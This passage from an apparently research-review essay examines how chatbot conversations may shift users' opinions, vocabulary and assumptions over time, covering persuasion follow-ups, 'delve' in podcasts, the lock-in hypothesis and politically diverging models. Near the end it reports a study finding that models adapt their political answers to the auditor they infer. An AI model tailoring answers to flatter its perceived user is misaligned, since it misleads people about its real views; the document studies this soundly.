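| Half fades | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nothing fades, but her family moves her back by 0.09 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Nothing fades, but her family moves her back by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the case, a year of the same daily reply moves her by more than a third of the scale or not at all, but an experiment with one reply would find a shift of 0.1 points in all of them. She should move less as she approaches the view the replies presuppose, but the largest figure also assumes that she is as easy to move on the last day as on the first.

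If Aldahoul and colleagues are right that uninstructed models have no effect on policy opinions, there are no effects to accumulate. But their experiment could not have detected a shift as small as 0.1 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about a million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The idea that small effects accumulate is therefore almost impossible to confirm or refute with single-session experiments.

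Small shifts can also matter because they affect many people. If a shift of 0.1 points changes the vote of one person in a thousand, 100,000 people in an electorate of 100 million will vote differently, which could decide a close election. People don't vote on what a person is, so a tiny average change in their assumptions about this has no comparable consequence.

### How long changes of opinion last

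Follow-up surveys show that most of AI's effect on political opinions fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again after 5 to 10 months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the AI had a large immediate effect but no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

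Changes in belief about conspiracy theories lasted better. Costello and colleagues found that the drop in belief after a dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo was undiminished after two months. Specific evidence against a claim may be easier to retain than a general case for a policy, but the studies differ in too many ways to show that this is the reason.

The political results suggest a more realistic figure for the woman's daily question. If about 40 per cent of a shift remains after a month and it fades steadily, about 97 per cent remains from one day to the next, and her total would level off at about 3 points. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers measured deliberate persuasion on political issues. A presupposition she never noticed might fade faster, since she has no argument to remember, or more slowly, since she has no reason to reconsider it.

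The follow-up study that comes closest to testing an assumption about knowledge measured intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective dialogue with an AI made people more humble than a control group (standardised effect 0.41), and the effect was the same size two weeks later. However, the margin of error allows for a loss of almost half, so the effect may have faded as fast as the effects on political opinions described above, which would have shrunk by about a third in that time. Researchers also designed the dialogue to increase humility, so the result shows that a chatbot can change a general attitude to knowledge for two weeks, but not that ordinary chatbots do.

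### Studies that follow users for weeks

Few researchers have followed the same users over time. *Talk2AI* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to one of four models. Participants then discussed a single topic, such as climate change or anxiety about mathematics, with that model for four weeks. Researchers can use the dataset to see whether opinions move steadily in one direction or go back and forth, and whether the models differ in their influence.

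*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to use a companion chatbot for three weeks or to join a control group. The study examined how far users came to see the chatbot as humanlike and how this affected their social lives, so it concerns the mind people attribute to one product rather than their views about minds in general. Such experiments are practical, since 155 people completed this one and most of them answered another survey four weeks later. Researchers could use the same design to measure users' assumptions about knowledge or personal control.

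### ChatGPT's words in human speech

Vocabulary is easier to track than belief, because people leave a public record of it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous", by having GPT models edit human texts and comparing the results with the originals. They then searched for these words in 824,634 podcast episodes, in a dataset that now runs to April 2026. They kept only unscripted conversations, where speakers have to come up with words themselves rather than paste them from ChatGPT.

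To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT does not favour. The combined use of these words had followed the same path as the word being studied before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers in science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44 per cent more than its control predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, although the increase was statistically clear for only 13. The effect on "delve" was much weaker in podcasts of all kinds (9 per cent), and its use fell slightly in sports podcasts.

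The rise of "delve" didn't last. By the most recent months, its use in the general sample was 35 per cent below the control. Many people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI-written text, and newer GPT models used it less, so speakers may have avoided it or come across it less often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common.

In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two names for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This is strong evidence that users can pick up a model's words without noticing, although the last measurement came minutes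 after the game.

However, people can use the same words without sharing beliefs. A person can start to say "mug" without adopting a view about mugs, because a synonym leaves the meaning of a sentence almost unchanged and so doesn't conflict with the speaker's other beliefs. Two podcast hosts can both "delve" into free will and reach opposite conclusions. Some words, such as "boundaries", can carry an assumption, but the daughter could use even that word to say that she wants none between herself and her parents. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential ways of thinking spread by the same route, but they can't tell from their data.

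### Narrowing in ideas and writing

Experiments on writing show a similar gap between text and belief. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative than those written without AI ideas, but the stories were also more alike.

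In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2023) analysed the text written by the model separately from the text written by people. Essays became more similar when people wrote with InstructGPT, a post-trained model, but not when they wrote with the base version of GPT-3. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed. The parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so there was no sign that their own ideas had become more alike.

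People may also restore some of the variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and others in which networks of participants revised one another's stories. Networks of only AI systems lost diversity, while networks that mixed people and AI systems balanced creativity and diversity better.

### The lock-in hypothesis

If people pick up words and views from models, later models will learn from those people. Researchers worry about "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the variety of the original human text. Developers can reduce that problem by filtering out AI-written text. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that filtering would not help if people's own behaviour had changed before anyone recorded it, and describes the long-run consequences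 as unknown.

Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that a feedback loop between AI models and their users could fix a population's beliefs in place. In their account, models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back, people become more confident in those beliefs, and the next models learn from these more confident people. Alternative beliefs become less common, until new evidence can hardly change the dominant one. The paper supports the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and data on how people use ChatGPT.

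#### The mathematical model

In the model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every person makes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI system combines everybody's current beliefs and reports the result, and each person takes it into account. With N participants including the AI system, the group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means treating another's belief as just as trustworthy as one's own.

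People go wrong because they treat the system's report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs. Each time a belief passes from the people to the system and back, the expression on the left multiplies its weight. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the result is 0.25, so old beliefs lose influence and new measurements lead the group to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the result is 4, so the weight of old beliefs quadruples on every round trip, while new measurements add the same small amount as before. The group becomes certain of whatever its early measurements happened to suggest.

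If the system adds up its users' confidence, more users make the left side larger and the condition easier to meet. If it averages their views instead, λ₁ is 1 ÷ (N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so lock-in requires people to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. They also acknowledge that fact-checking, and knowledge that models gain without human input, could counteract the loop.

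The model also fits facts better than assumptions. People can keep measuring a river's depth, but they can't measure whether a daughter is first of all an individual. A society could still settle on one answer to that question, perhaps more easily because no new evidence would disturb it, but the mathematics doesn't cover that case.

#### The simulation

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano play 100 people with different opinions taken from an online debating forum. The same model played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their opinions, following instructions about how much to trust the authority. On all four topics, which included whether population decline benefits the young, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

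No people took part, so the result applies only to one model, GPT-4.1 nano. The model was responding to itself, under instructions to trust what it read, and the simulated people had no friends, newspapers or new evidence. In one run, on a scale from 0 to 1, opinions began with an average near the middle and ended at about 0.9. Averaging alone would have left them in the middle, so the drift must come from how the model summarises and revises opinions, and people might not do the same.

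#### The usage data

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They expected the variety to decrease over time, and to decrease faster after each model update.

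The evidence for a general decline was mixed. Messages on these topics became less varied for GPT-4 but more varied for GPT-3.5. The evidence was clearer around updates, where the trend on the main measure turned downwards at all three updates with available data. To check whether individuals had changed, the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users. All six measures for these users pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not.

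These data record what people typed, which is a poor guide to what they believe. Someone who stops asking about religion may still have the same faith, or may have found a better place to discuss it. An update can also change what a model is good at and therefore what people use it for. With only three updates, it is hard to rule out coincidence, and outsiders can't check how much each one had learned from users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

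Lock-in could also affect one person at a time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in a simulation. An assistant that matches a user's values earns the user's trust, so the user relies on it more. Its influence then holds the user to the preferences it learned earlier. If this happened to the woman with the job offer, it would preserve her old view of family rather than replace it with everyone else's.

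### Rival models and the users who choose them

Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model has only one AI system. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen when several compete. It draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

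Törnberg and colleagues then trained two copies of each model on feedback from simulated users, 90 per cent of whom were Democrats for one copy and Republicans for the other. Afterwards, the copies gave different answers to between 12 and 41 per cent of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. Some of these differences may be random, but on average they followed party lines in every run. In a smaller test, fully mixing the two groups' feedback reduced the disagreement from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent.

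Törnberg and colleagues combined these effects in a simulation of 5,000 users and four AI models. Small initial differences between the models attracted different users, whose feedback pushed the models further apart. This happened only if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to their users' feedback. With plausible values for these two factors, the models sometimes moved apart and sometimes did not. The researchers have not shown that users notice the differences produced by such training, and real companies may filter or balance feedback.

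The two feedback loops have opposite results because one pools people's views and the other keeps them separate. Mixing feedback from all users would prevent models from drifting apart politically, but it would also bring them closer to the conditions for lock-in.

Some rival systems already differ in political slant. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's model. Nine in ten of Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans read as if they had a more conservative author than the Wikipedia versions, but only about half of its biographies of Democrats did. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes newer chatbots on conservative social media sites, though these chatbots perform unevenly.

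Other rival chatbots differ less than they seem to. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on issues in that year's Swedish election. GPT usually wrote balanced text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often supported one side. Yet the output of every chatbot except Grok tended towards the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats. Grok's was tied between the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates. A chatbot's measured slant may also depend on the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that standard tests partly measure how models adapt to the person they appear to be answering.

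Competition between chatbots is a better safeguard against shared opinions than against shared assumptions, because people can choose a chatbot that suits them only if they notice how it differs from the others. A Republican may switch from Claude to Grok for political reasons, but both may treat a decision about her ageing parents as hers alone.

### Schools, newspapers and search engines

Chatbots are also only one source among many. In Verasight's September 2025 survey, *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, 53 per cent of US adults said they never used the models for this purpose. After the British election of July 2024, television was still the most common source of political information, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*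 reports that few people want to talk to political chatbots, which makes deliberate persuasion harder. These figures may have changed since, and they don't cover the personal questions that reveal most about a model's assumptions.

The British researchers also randomly assigned people to look into political topics with a chatbot or by searching the internet. Both groups gained about the same amount of political knowledge. Chatbot answers and search results could still differ in the assumptions they contain.

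Newspapers don't always move readers in the direction of their slant. In *Does the Media Matter?* (2009), Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave people in Virginia free subscriptions to the liberal Washington Post or the conservative Washington Times before an election. Neither paper detectably changed readers' stated opinions on issues, but both made readers more likely to support the Democratic candidate. The slant of a chatbot's text might likewise be a poor predictor of its effect on users.

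Social media provides the closest model for a longer test. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made users' political opinions more conservative. An earlier experiment that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effect, so even a seven-week result from one platform may not hold on another. Researchers could run a similar experiment with two chatbots that give the same facts, one beginning from the individual and the other from the family.

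Years of repetition at school can change students' political views. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) examined a new curriculum in China, where provinces introduced the textbooks in different years. Students who had studied it trusted officials more and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. Schools can require pupils to study one account for years and test them on it. Chatbot users can ignore an answer or ask someone else, though they may keep asking chatbots questions for the rest of their lives.
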